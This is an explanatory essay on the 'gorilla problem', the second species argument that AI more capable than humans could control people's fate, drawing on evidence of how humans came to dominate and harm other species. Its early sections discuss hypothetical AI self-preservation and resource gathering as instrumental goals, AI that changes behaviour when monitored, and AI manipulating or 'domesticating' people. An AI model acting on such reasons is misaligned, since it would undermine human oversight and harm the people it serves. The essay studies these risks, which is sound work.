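# Why humans dominate other species, and whether AI would need pain, a survival instinct or greed to threaten people

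## The comparison between animals under humans and humans under AI

Gorillas are far stronger than humans, yet their survival depends on what humans do. Some researchers argue by analogy that people's survival could come to depend on what artificial intelligence (AI) does if it becomes more capable than humans. Others think the comparison is misleading because evolution gave humans a will to survive and to rise above others, and computers have no such history.

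Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservation work has since brought their number up to around 1,000, according to the online magazine Information Matters. So a species under human control need not fare badly, but its fate depends on what people decide. The comparison with humans under AI is about this loss of control.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed human dominance to the human brain, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He wrote that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. He wrote that around ten million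 years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the comparison part of a longer argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do.) He called it the second species argument and equated it with Russell's problem. Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AI systems will eventually do that kind of work better than people. If those systems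 do not want to obey, he argues, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reduced the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, that this is scary. He called the argument very far from airtight and noted one weakness, that people get to build these "aliens". Bostrom counts this as humanity's one advantage, because humans make the first move. The ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. This difference is reassuring only to the extent that developers can choose what they build. In his *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, Carlsmith doubts that they understand their systems well enough to be sure of controlling them.

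### The argument and the main reply

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans control the fate of other species because humans are more capable than they are.
2. AI systems may come to exceed human capability.
3. Those systems may have goals that conflict with human goals.
4. They could then control the fate of humans.

Controlling a species' fate can involve more than killing it off. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses human treatment of animals, including domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption, as a model for the risks of AI. One risk it describes is that an AI might "domesticate" humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy.

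Ngo's own version splits the step about goals into two claims. The first is that the systems would be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, and the second is that those goals would be misaligned, meaning aimed at outcomes people do not want. In his conclusion he ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that people will build systems much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that such systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own. Because each probability assumes the earlier claims hold, the probability that all of them hold is found by multiplying. If, for illustration, each of four claims had a probability of 80 per cent, the whole argument would have a probability of about 41 per cent.

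Ngo also concedes that, besides intelligence, humans needed what he calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" to succeed. If so, a machine with intelligence but no such drive might stay harmless.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and made intelligence a way for primates to gain rank. In their view, AI systems have no urge to survive or dominate because they never went through natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* states the objection in terms of gorillas: natural selection shaped both them and us, so why would a machine with a different origin want to dominate anyone?

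The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence provides the means to achieve a goal but not the goal itself. Russell holds much the same view in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He takes it from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car that accepts any address as its destination and won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 if it becomes a better driver.

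Zador and LeCun conclude that machine intelligence will serve whatever goals people set for it. Russell answers that even a machine with a harmless goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that this very old argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

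### Two meanings of "dominate"

Some of the disagreement comes from using "dominance" in two senses. Ecological dominance is one species' power to decide whether and how others live. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) gives the example that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way. Social dominance is high rank within one's own group, such as an office bully's over his colleagues.

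A farmer who drains a marsh has ecological dominance over its frogs. He neither has nor wants a rank among them, and he may be a very meek person.

Bostrom and Russell are concerned with ecological dominance. Zador and LeCun also begin with the fear that machines will replace humans as the dominant form of life, but much of their explanation concerns social dominance. They point to apes and elephants to show that the desire for rank does not come with intelligence. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, similarly writes that the fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Even if they are right, a machine with no desire for rank might still treat people as the farmer treats the frogs. The argument that AI would lack a survival instinct is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on rank.

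### Capability, goals and drives

Capability is how well a system can bring about outcomes across many situations. A cook who can make a decent dinner in any kitchen, from whatever is in the fridge, is more capable than one who needs a particular recipe and a familiar stove. AI researchers often use "intelligence" in this sense. One of them, Shane Legg, defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

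Breadth of ability matters in this comparison. A calculator has very little intelligence on Legg's definition because it can only do arithmetic. This answers an objection to the second species argument that AI Impacts lists, that a calculator beats every human at sums but dominates nobody. Russell makes a related point about chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, but still depend on human goodwill.

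Capability is also separate from inclination. A locksmith can open every door in the street and may have no wish to.

The basic distinction for understanding a system's inclinations is between final and instrumental goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definitions. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. If someone runs for a train to see a friend in hospital, the visit is the final goal and catching the train is an instrumental one. If the friend comes home early, the person no longer has a reason to catch the train.

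Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals. Transpolitica gives the example of money, since people who want quite different things from life mostly want enough of it. The instrumental goals that Swoboda and colleagues name include self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's cognitive abilities and protecting one's existing goals from change.

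A drive is a built-in motivation that works without any such reasoning. A man who eats lunch because he is hungry acts on a drive. If he has no appetite but eats because his doctor has told him to build up strength before surgery, he acts on an instrumental goal, though an onlooker would see the same meal. A survival instinct is a drive to stay alive, or in operation, for its own sake. It makes a walker step back from a cliff edge before thinking about it. Zador and LeCun deny that machines have drives of this kind. Russell's claim concerns instrumental goals, so evidence that a machine has no drives would not refute it.

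Greed is a desire for more that having more does not satisfy. A couple who save for a house deposit and stop once they have it want money, but they are not greedy. A man is greedy if he can already pay for everything he plans to do and still wants the next million as much as he wanted the first.

Pain is an unpleasant feeling. When someone touches a hot pan, nerves in the skin detect the heat and the arm pulls back. Biologists call the detection of damage nociception, and it can happen without any feeling. A smoke alarm also detects something harmful and reacts to it, but few people think it suffers.

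In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to reach a goal, such as a program that searches for flights, books one, and books another if the airline cancels. A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then train further to follow instructions and do tasks. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, and phone keyboards use a simpler, related system to suggest words. A language model can work as an agent when it is connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line.

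Reward is the number that a reinforcement-learning system is trained to increase. The system tries actions, a scoring rule assigns a number to the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward can be points in a video game or a count of correct answers, and Russell notes that the algorithms accept any reward signal. The technical definition does not imply that the system feels anything when the number goes up, although the everyday word suggests a treat that somebody enjoys.

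### Whether AI could do harm, would have reason to, and would feel anything

Public debate about AI often fails to separate whether a system could harm people, whether it would have a reason to, and whether it would feel anything, though the answers can differ.

Whether an AI could threaten people depends on its capability and on what people connect it to. It does not need goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish accidents and misuse from cases in which an AI adopts goals against human interests. They cite Urbina and colleagues (2022), who showed that a system built to design medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Mitchell, who doubts that language models want anything, told Quanta Magazine that with access to a bank account the models could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

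By late 2026 AI agents were capable enough to make this comparison a practical matter. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four human hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March, though it adds that humans remain central to the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. The abilities are uneven. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from company data that agents do far worse in real work than the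 benchmark trends suggest.

Whether a system would have a reason to do harm depends on its goals and on what stands in their way. It could have the ability without a reason, like a locksmith with no wish to break into houses, or a reason without the ability. Russell and LeCun disagree mostly about whether AI would have a reason, since neither thinks that capability by itself creates a wish to hurt anyone.

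*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that an AI that can tell when people are monitoring it, and changes its behaviour accordingly, could be dangerous even if it were completely unconscious. Carlsmith likewise complains that people persistently confuse sentience, the capacity to feel, with the kind of agency that might kill them. He also warns against assuming that every dangerous AI would lack an inner life. Human murderers have one, and some of the AIs that might kill people could have one too.

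## What gave humans power over other species

The argument starts with the claim that humans control the fate of other species because humans are more capable. If capability means being able to bring about outcomes, this is almost true by definition and doesn't explain where the ability came from. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the writer Magnus Vinding complains that people who write about AI switch between this broad sense of intelligence and a narrower one, the mental ability of a single brain or computer. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and there would be no more energy to run them.

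The main explanations for human power over other species are individual intelligence, knowledge that builds up over generations, and cooperation among large numbers of people. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

### Individual brain power

Both anatomy and comparisons among living primates favour brain power as the explanation for human dominance. Australopiths, early relatives of humans, had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that brain size has tripled since then, and that the human brain is now more than five times as large as expected for an animal of our size. In *Reading wild minds*, seven primate species played simple competitive games against people. Species with larger brains were better at working out what an opponent had in mind, but species that lived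 in larger groups were not. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) describes the standard account, in which general intelligence lets humans adapt almost any environment to themselves, while other animals have to fit the one they are in.

A large brain does not by itself give an animal power over others. Vinding notes that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans do. He thinks humans also needed skilful hands, upright walking and vocal cords, and would have been almost helpless if they had lacked any one of these. Brain size is also only a rough guide to ability. Ravens have far smaller brains than great apes but perform about as well on physical and social tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

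The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discusses whether cleverer animals generally control less clever ones. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which quite often kill them. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no region where the cleverest animal controls the local ecosystem, except where humans live. If so, humans are the only example supporting the rule that intelligence brings dominance.

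Neanderthals are a closer comparison. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they made tools and hunted large animals in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Yet they never became numerous, and they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. This suggests that a large brain is not enough for dominance. However, brains of the same size can differ in organisation, so Neanderthals may have been less able in ways we cannot tell from their skulls. Researchers also disagree about why they died out, and small populations or a changing climate may have mattered more than any difference in ability.

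Our own species is a clearer example, because its power grew while its brain stayed roughly the same. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Klotz estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago, compared with more than eight billion today. Better brains cannot explain much of that growth. People had already settled in the Arctic before farming began, and prehistoric hunters probably helped to wipe out many large animals. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter on the forum post, therefore overstates the case when he claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But most of the increase in human power came long after the increase in brain size.

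Human brains may have grown for reasons other than the advantages of intelligence. In the mathematical model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss, natural selection favours traits that determine fertility, and the large brain evolves as a by-product. They also warn against inferring too much from correlations. If large-brained species live in large groups, group life may have favoured bigger brains, or bigger brains may have made group life possible.

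### How cumulative culture works

Culture is cumulative when each generation adds to what the last one worked out. Other animals have traditions, and chimpanzees in different places use different tools. But according to *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022), no one has observed chimpanzee techniques building up beyond tools or sequences of three to five parts.

In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), the cultural evolution researchers Richerson and Boyd describe the human process, which in outline has four steps.

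1. Somebody improves a technique. Individual intelligence matters most at this point, because few other people have seen the improvement and could copy it.
2. Others compare the versions they have seen and copy the one that seems to work best. The more versions they can compare, the faster good ones spread.
3. When people cannot tell which version is best, they do what most others do or imitate someone with prestige.
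4. Children learn the result, and the process starts again from there.

Through this process, many people of modest intelligence can develop methods over many generations that no single inventor could. None of them has to understand the whole technique. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork came after a series of worse designs.

Richerson and Boyd take one example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Bitter manioc is a root crop that contains cyanide, and people can make it safe by leaching it thoroughly in water and toasting it. A cook trying to work out the method for herself might wash the root until the bitterness is gone, eat some and feel fine. But even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term. If she fell ill years later, she would have little reason to blame a food she had eaten every day.

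A clever cook who had inherited the full method could make the opposite mistake. She might notice that the last hours of leaching don't change the taste, and skip them to save work. She would be safer copying her elders without knowing why they leached the roots for so long. A population can still arrive at the method without anyone understanding it if, for example, families that leach their roots longer stay healthier and their neighbours imitate them.

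Culture also grows when people combine techniques that began separately. Migliano and Vinicius date the controlled use of fire to at least 780,000 years ago, pigment production to about 315,000 years ago and shellfish gathering to 164,000 years ago. By 100,000 years ago, people in Africa had combined such skills in workshops that processed ochre, using materials from several places.

### Young children compared with apes

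According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, children who haven't started school should be much better than apes at social problems but not at physical ones. If humans instead simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem.

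Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. None had seen the tests before. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding simple tools. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, following communicative cues and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

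| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
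| Working out what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children succeeded roughly twice as often as either ape. The gap was by far the widest in learning from a demonstration, the skill that cumulative culture depends on most.

The children did do better at some physical tasks, such as using a noise to find a reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have affected the results. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no significant effect of using human partners, and that the children were shyer during testing than the apes. Later research suggests that chimpanzees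 have some grasp of what others believe. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which they looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be.

The study also compares toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. It supports the claim that children start with an ape's grasp of the physical world and a much greater ability to learn from others. It gives no reason to think that adult humans are only as good as chimpanzees at reasoning about physical problems.

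Culture may in turn have made brains better. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have had more chance to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports that Sumatrans solved problems better than Borneans when both were tested in zoos under similar conditions. This fits the idea that opportunities to learn from others favour cleverer animals over evolutionary time, though comparing two species cannot rule out other causes.

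### What cooperation adds

People can only copy what they see. According to Migliano and Vinicius, a male chimpanzee may watch about 20 adult males use tools over a lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer. Chimpanzee groups are often hostile when they meet, whereas hunter-gatherers live and share food with unrelated people, and their families move camp every 16 days on average. In the Kalahari, one person may keep up to 15 gift-exchange partners, some as much as 100 miles away.

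A low-ranking chimpanzee also often can't get close enough to a skilled one to watch it properly, and Migliano and Vinicius think hierarchy is the main reason chimpanzees copy each other so poorly. But hierarchy doesn't easily explain why the chimpanzees tested by Herrmann and colleagues mostly failed to copy a human demonstrator they watched in individual sessions. Chimpanzees probably lack both the opportunity and the ability to copy well.

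Cooperation also helped humans support large brains, which use a lot of energy. Richerson and Boyd describe a limit on brain size, the "grey ceiling", above which a species would breed too slowly to be safe from extinction. Humans got past this limit because other people helped mothers feed their children. The shortest interval between human births is only a little more than half that of other apes, so human populations can grow faster even though human children take longer to grow up.

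Cooperation is not enough without culture. Ants cooperate extremely well, as one commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* remarks, but an ant colony does not hand down better nest designs. The evidence best fits a combination of three factors: humans had brains that were good at learning from others, lived among many people worth learning from, and had a very long time to build on what they learned. Nobody has established the exact order in which these developed.

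### Rank within a species and power over other species

Zador and LeCun argue in their Scientific American article that intelligence does not produce a desire for dominance. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, and females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over females, which Zador and LeCun take as a sign that the desire for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us".

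All these examples are about rank within a species. Orangutans have no ambition to rule anyone, yet their survival depends on humans. The remark about human leaders is even weaker evidence. A president and a cleverer adviser are much closer in ability than a person and an elephant, and the president's power comes from laws and institutions that both accept. We can learn little from their relationship about what would happen if one side were far more capable and did not accept the institutions.

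Hierarchy may even have hindered humans in gaining power over other species. If Migliano and Vinicius are right, human culture could build up partly because early human groups became less hierarchical than those of other apes. The desire for status also varies with circumstances. Richerson and Boyd describe a study of Ache hunters in South America, who had to choose between a band where they would stand out and a band with other good hunters, where their families would get more meat. Most single men chose to stand out, while fathers overwhelmingly chose the band with more meat.

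Two parts of Zador and LeCun's argument about rank also hold for power between species. Intelligence does not by itself create a desire to control anything, and a clever animal does not automatically gain power over less clever ones. Elephants and orangutans illustrate both points.

Ngo concedes that humans also needed a drive to survive and thrive, which complicates the premise. Gorillas and other animals have this drive too, so it can't explain why humans control gorillas and not the other way round. But it could still have been necessary. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door did not, but anyone predicting a fire on the Moon would have to ask about oxygen. Likewise, someone comparing an animal with a machine can't assume that both have the drive, as they could with two animals.

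Humans control other species both because they are more capable and because, like other animals, they keep using their abilities for their own ends. The same argument applies to AI only if something would make an AI keep using its abilities for its own ends too. That might be an instinct, but a long-term goal might do just as well.

### One clever machine or many copies

Culture, not just individual brain power, made humans dominant, so a single system with a superior mind is a poor model of the machine to worry about. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that most people alive today would soon die in their ancestors' environment unless they could learn from hunter-gatherers. He has a physics degree and doubts it would help him make bronze. A brilliant machine with no access to human knowledge, tools or helpers would be in much the same position.

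Many copies of an AI system that shared what they learned would be more like early humans, but with the written human record as a far better starting point. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo considers the possibility that copying AGIs, cooperation between them and cultural learning could help lead to superintelligence. Today's language models already have part of what this requires, since developers train them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

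However, the number of AI copies is a poor measure of how fast they would learn as a group. Human culture improves because people try different things and others choose among the results. A thousand identical copies may all try the same thing, leaving no alternatives to choose from. If one copy does discover a better method during a task, the others benefit only if it leaves a record they can use or if developers train later versions on the result.

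*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) uses the history of culture to argue against comparing the gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no technology that builds on earlier technology to having a great deal of it. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences and argues that nobody can repeat them. Future AI may improve human physics, but it can't go from no physics to some. Humans can already work out what limits physics sets on any future computer, and can use economics and game theory to reason about how advanced systems would behave, whereas a chimpanzee can understand nothing comparable about humans.

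Vinding also rejects the view that all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence and that AI will soon be far above them. His example is chess, where a beginner is rated around 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. He concludes that people overestimate the chance that one AI will suddenly pull far ahead of everybody else, because they think a better brain put humans far ahead of other species, when it took thousands of years of shared work. He adds that this is no reason for complacency.

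The chess example does not settle much, because a small gap on a scale can decide a contest, and humans could lose even if they were well above beginner level. By Vinding's own figures, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect a winning percentage of about 1.5.

The best reply to his main criticism is that a difference of degree can be enough. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* list several ways AI could build up knowledge faster than people. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while a trained AI might be copied in minutes. Experts retire and die, and a discovery in one field can take decades to reach another, whereas a single system could know every field at once. One commenter imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. He expects he would be completely lost after a few such days, even though he would still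 have language, science and an ordinary human brain.

Human history also supports this reply. Klotz observes that groups with more advanced technology have tended to prevail over groups with less, often within decades or centuries. Disease and local alliances helped in some conquests. But the winners did not have a zero-to-one advantage, since both sides had language and cumulative culture.

Unlike chimpanzees, AI can also learn from human culture. Humans have a lasting advantage over chimpanzees because chimpanzees cannot read our books or run our machines. Our books give us much less of an advantage over an AI system that has learned from them.

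Vinding answers that software has been easy to copy and edit for decades, and that engineers have long used their best computers to design better ones, without any runaway growth. When he made this point in 2018, he listed meaningful conversation among the things computers couldn't do. Language models can now do it, and OpenAI's 2026 figures suggest that its agents can complete a fair share of short research tasks without help. His point about physical limits has held up better. However fast an AI thinks, someone still has to mine and transport the materials for new hardware and assemble the machines.

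The comparison with gorillas also leaves out this dependence. Humans never needed gorillas to feed them or repair their bodies. Vinding notes that computers do not repair themselves but rely on people and specialised tools spread across the whole economy. As long as this is true, people have leverage over AI that gorillas never had over humans, though it will weaken if machines take over more of the work.

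## Why humans harm the species they dominate

People harm other animals by farming and hunting them, by destroying their habitat while doing something else, and sometimes through cruelty for its own sake. How much of the harm comes from each matters for the argument about AI, because if most of it came from cruelty or hatred, a machine without such feelings might be much less dangerous than a human.

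### How far humans have displaced other mammals

Biologists often compare species by biomass, the combined weight of all their living members. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, or roughly 3 kilograms per person. Wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, humans 390 million and livestock 630 million. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) adds that farmed pigs weigh as much as all the world's whales, dolphins, seals and sea otters.

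The same research group has since produced estimates going back to 1850, rounded in the table. The figures for land mammals and the 1850 figure for humans and their animals come from Our World in Data. The rest come from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

| Weight in million tonnes | 1850 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
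| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

Wild mammals made up around half the weight of all mammals in 1850 and about 5 per cent in 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

The estimates of wild mammals' total weight are rough. Greenspoon and colleagues give a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes for land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine mammals. According to Our World in Data, they had population counts for only about 6 per cent of land mammal species, though these species account for most of the weight, and used a statistical model for the others. The figures for 1850 are even less certain.

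Santini and colleagues objected to the method. They multiplied local population densities by the area over which each species lives, and got a total weight of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers mostly measure densities where animals are common, so the critics' method gives totals that are far too high. It would mean that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1. The reply is convincing for well-monitored species like these kangaroos. Even 55 million tonnes would be less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

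Biomass is a poor measure of humans' effect on small animals. Wild land animals, including insects and other invertebrates, together weigh roughly ten times as much as humans, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025).

### Farmed animals

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is about eleven animals for each person alive. Most were chickens, and ducks came second at 4.2 billion. The total rose 1.85 per cent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population.

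The true number of deaths is higher. Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, notes that some countries report incomplete data for some species. The total excludes fish because the FAO records them by weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes that the count also excludes animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* adds that it omits the male chicks that the egg industry kills. Hatcheries kill these chicks because they will never lay eggs and cost money to feed, not out of hostility towards them.

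People do all this for food, and the businesses involved do it for profit. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts world meat production in 2024 at 374 million tonnes, or a little over 4 kilograms for each land animal killed. A farmer may be fond of his animals and still send them to slaughter, and the people who eat them seldom think about them at all. They want the meat, and the killing is a means of getting it.

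People breed farmed animals in enormous numbers, so these species are in no danger of extinction. But Green Queen, a news site on alternative proteins, cites an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals live on factory farms. A dominated species can be far more numerous than it would otherwise be while its members live badly. So human survival under AI would not be enough to show that things had gone well for people.

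### Hunting wild animals

Whaling was the main reason the total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million today. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, industrial hunting in the middle of the twentieth century did most of the damage. Whalers wanted meat, baleen, and oil for lamps, soap and margarine, and they didn't need to dislike whales to kill them for these products.

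Estimates of how many whales there were before whaling depend partly on guesswork. *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* combines historical reconstructions, expert opinion and models. For 47 species without better information, it assumes that numbers before whaling were the same as today, so it probably understates the loss.

Hunting may have had an even greater effect long before industry. *Destructive by nature* (Cardini, 2025) recounts that almost 180 species of large land animals, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and cave lions, died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. In South America, no plant-eater heavier than a tonne survived. The human population at the time may have been only half that of present-day London.

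Researchers still dispute whether humans or the climate caused these extinctions. Modern humans were spreading across the world then, but the last ice age was also reaching its peak and then ending. Archaeologists have found few sites where human remains or tools lie with the remains of the extinct animals, and it is often hard to match people's arrival in a region with a particular extinction. Cardini cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions. Most of these animals had survived earlier swings in climate, which is one reason to suspect humans. Hunters could also have wiped out populations that a changing climate had already reduced.

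If hunters were responsible for the extinctions, they could have caused them by hunting for food, without meaning to or even knowing it. Large animals breed slowly. Suppose a herd of 1,000 can grow by 2 per cent a year, which is 20 animals. If hunters kill 22 every year, the herd shrinks by only two animals in the first year but is gone in about 120 years, so no hunter would live to see the whole decline.

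Estimates of how much wildlife was lost vary widely. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* (2021) attributes the decline in land mammals to hunting and the spread of farmland. In *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) compare estimates of 200 million and 800 million tonnes for the weight of plant-eating mammals in the late ice age, and think the higher one is more reliable. If so, wild mammals declined by even more than 85 per cent. But livestock have replaced the wild herds, and the total weight of large plant-eaters would be only somewhat greater now than it was then.

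### Habitat loss and other side effects

In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, ranked the direct causes of damage to nature. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by the direct exploitation of animals and plants, climate change, pollution and invasive species. In the oceans, exploitation, mainly fishing, did the most damage, while on land habitat loss did more damage than hunting.

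Humans have turned much of the habitat into farmland. Livestock production takes up over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that pasture covers 70 per cent of the deforested area in the Amazon. A rancher who clears forest there wants grass for his cattle, and he would clear it even if no monkeys or jaguars lived in it.

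A butcher or a whaler needs animals, so he has some reason to make sure there will be more of them. But a rancher who clears a forest gains nothing from its jaguars, alive or dead. A species that has nothing humans want can lose its home without anyone making a decision about that species.

Habitat loss and hunting also make each other worse. *Circling the drain* (Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich, 2022) describes how deforestation in Veracruz, Mexico, left large animals with too little forest and let poachers into areas they could not reach before. It also reports that 338 vertebrate species have gone extinct since 1500, most of them in the last 120 years. Dirzo and colleagues consider this count a poor measure of the damage, because a species can lose most of its local populations long before it goes extinct.

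### Cruelty for its own sake

Some people kill animals for pleasure. The Roman emperor Augustus boasted in the *Res Gestae*, his account of his achievements, that about 3,500 African animals had died in the 26 hunts he staged for the public. The crowds came to watch the killing, so a substitute for meat or hides would not have satisfied them.

Cruelty is harder to count than slaughter because much of it is private or illegal. But it would have to be extremely common to harm as many animals as farming does. At the 2024 rate, slaughterhouses kill 3,500 animals in less than two seconds.

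Hostility is a more common motive than cruelty, and it usually has a practical cause. European farmers shot and poisoned wolves for centuries, and many no doubt hated them for eating sheep. That hatred may have made the killing more thorough than protecting the flock required.

### What happened to the gorillas

Fewer than 620 mountain gorillas were left in the 1980s, according to Senckenberg, a German natural history society. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) puts the number in the Virunga Mountains, one of their two remaining ranges, at 242 in 1981. Scott (2026), in *Endangered Mountain Gorillas See Rare Twin Birth in Congo's Virunga Park*, attributes the decline to poaching, armed conflict and habitat loss.

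The remaining threats have similar origins. TRT World's *Endangered mountain gorilla population recovers to over 1,000* lists farmers moving onto gorilla land, in one of the most densely populated rural parts of Africa, and poachers who hunt for bushmeat or for trophies to sell abroad. A Ugandan wildlife official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) also counts human diseases among the biggest dangers. People can infect gorillas just by coming close to them, even when they come because they love gorillas.

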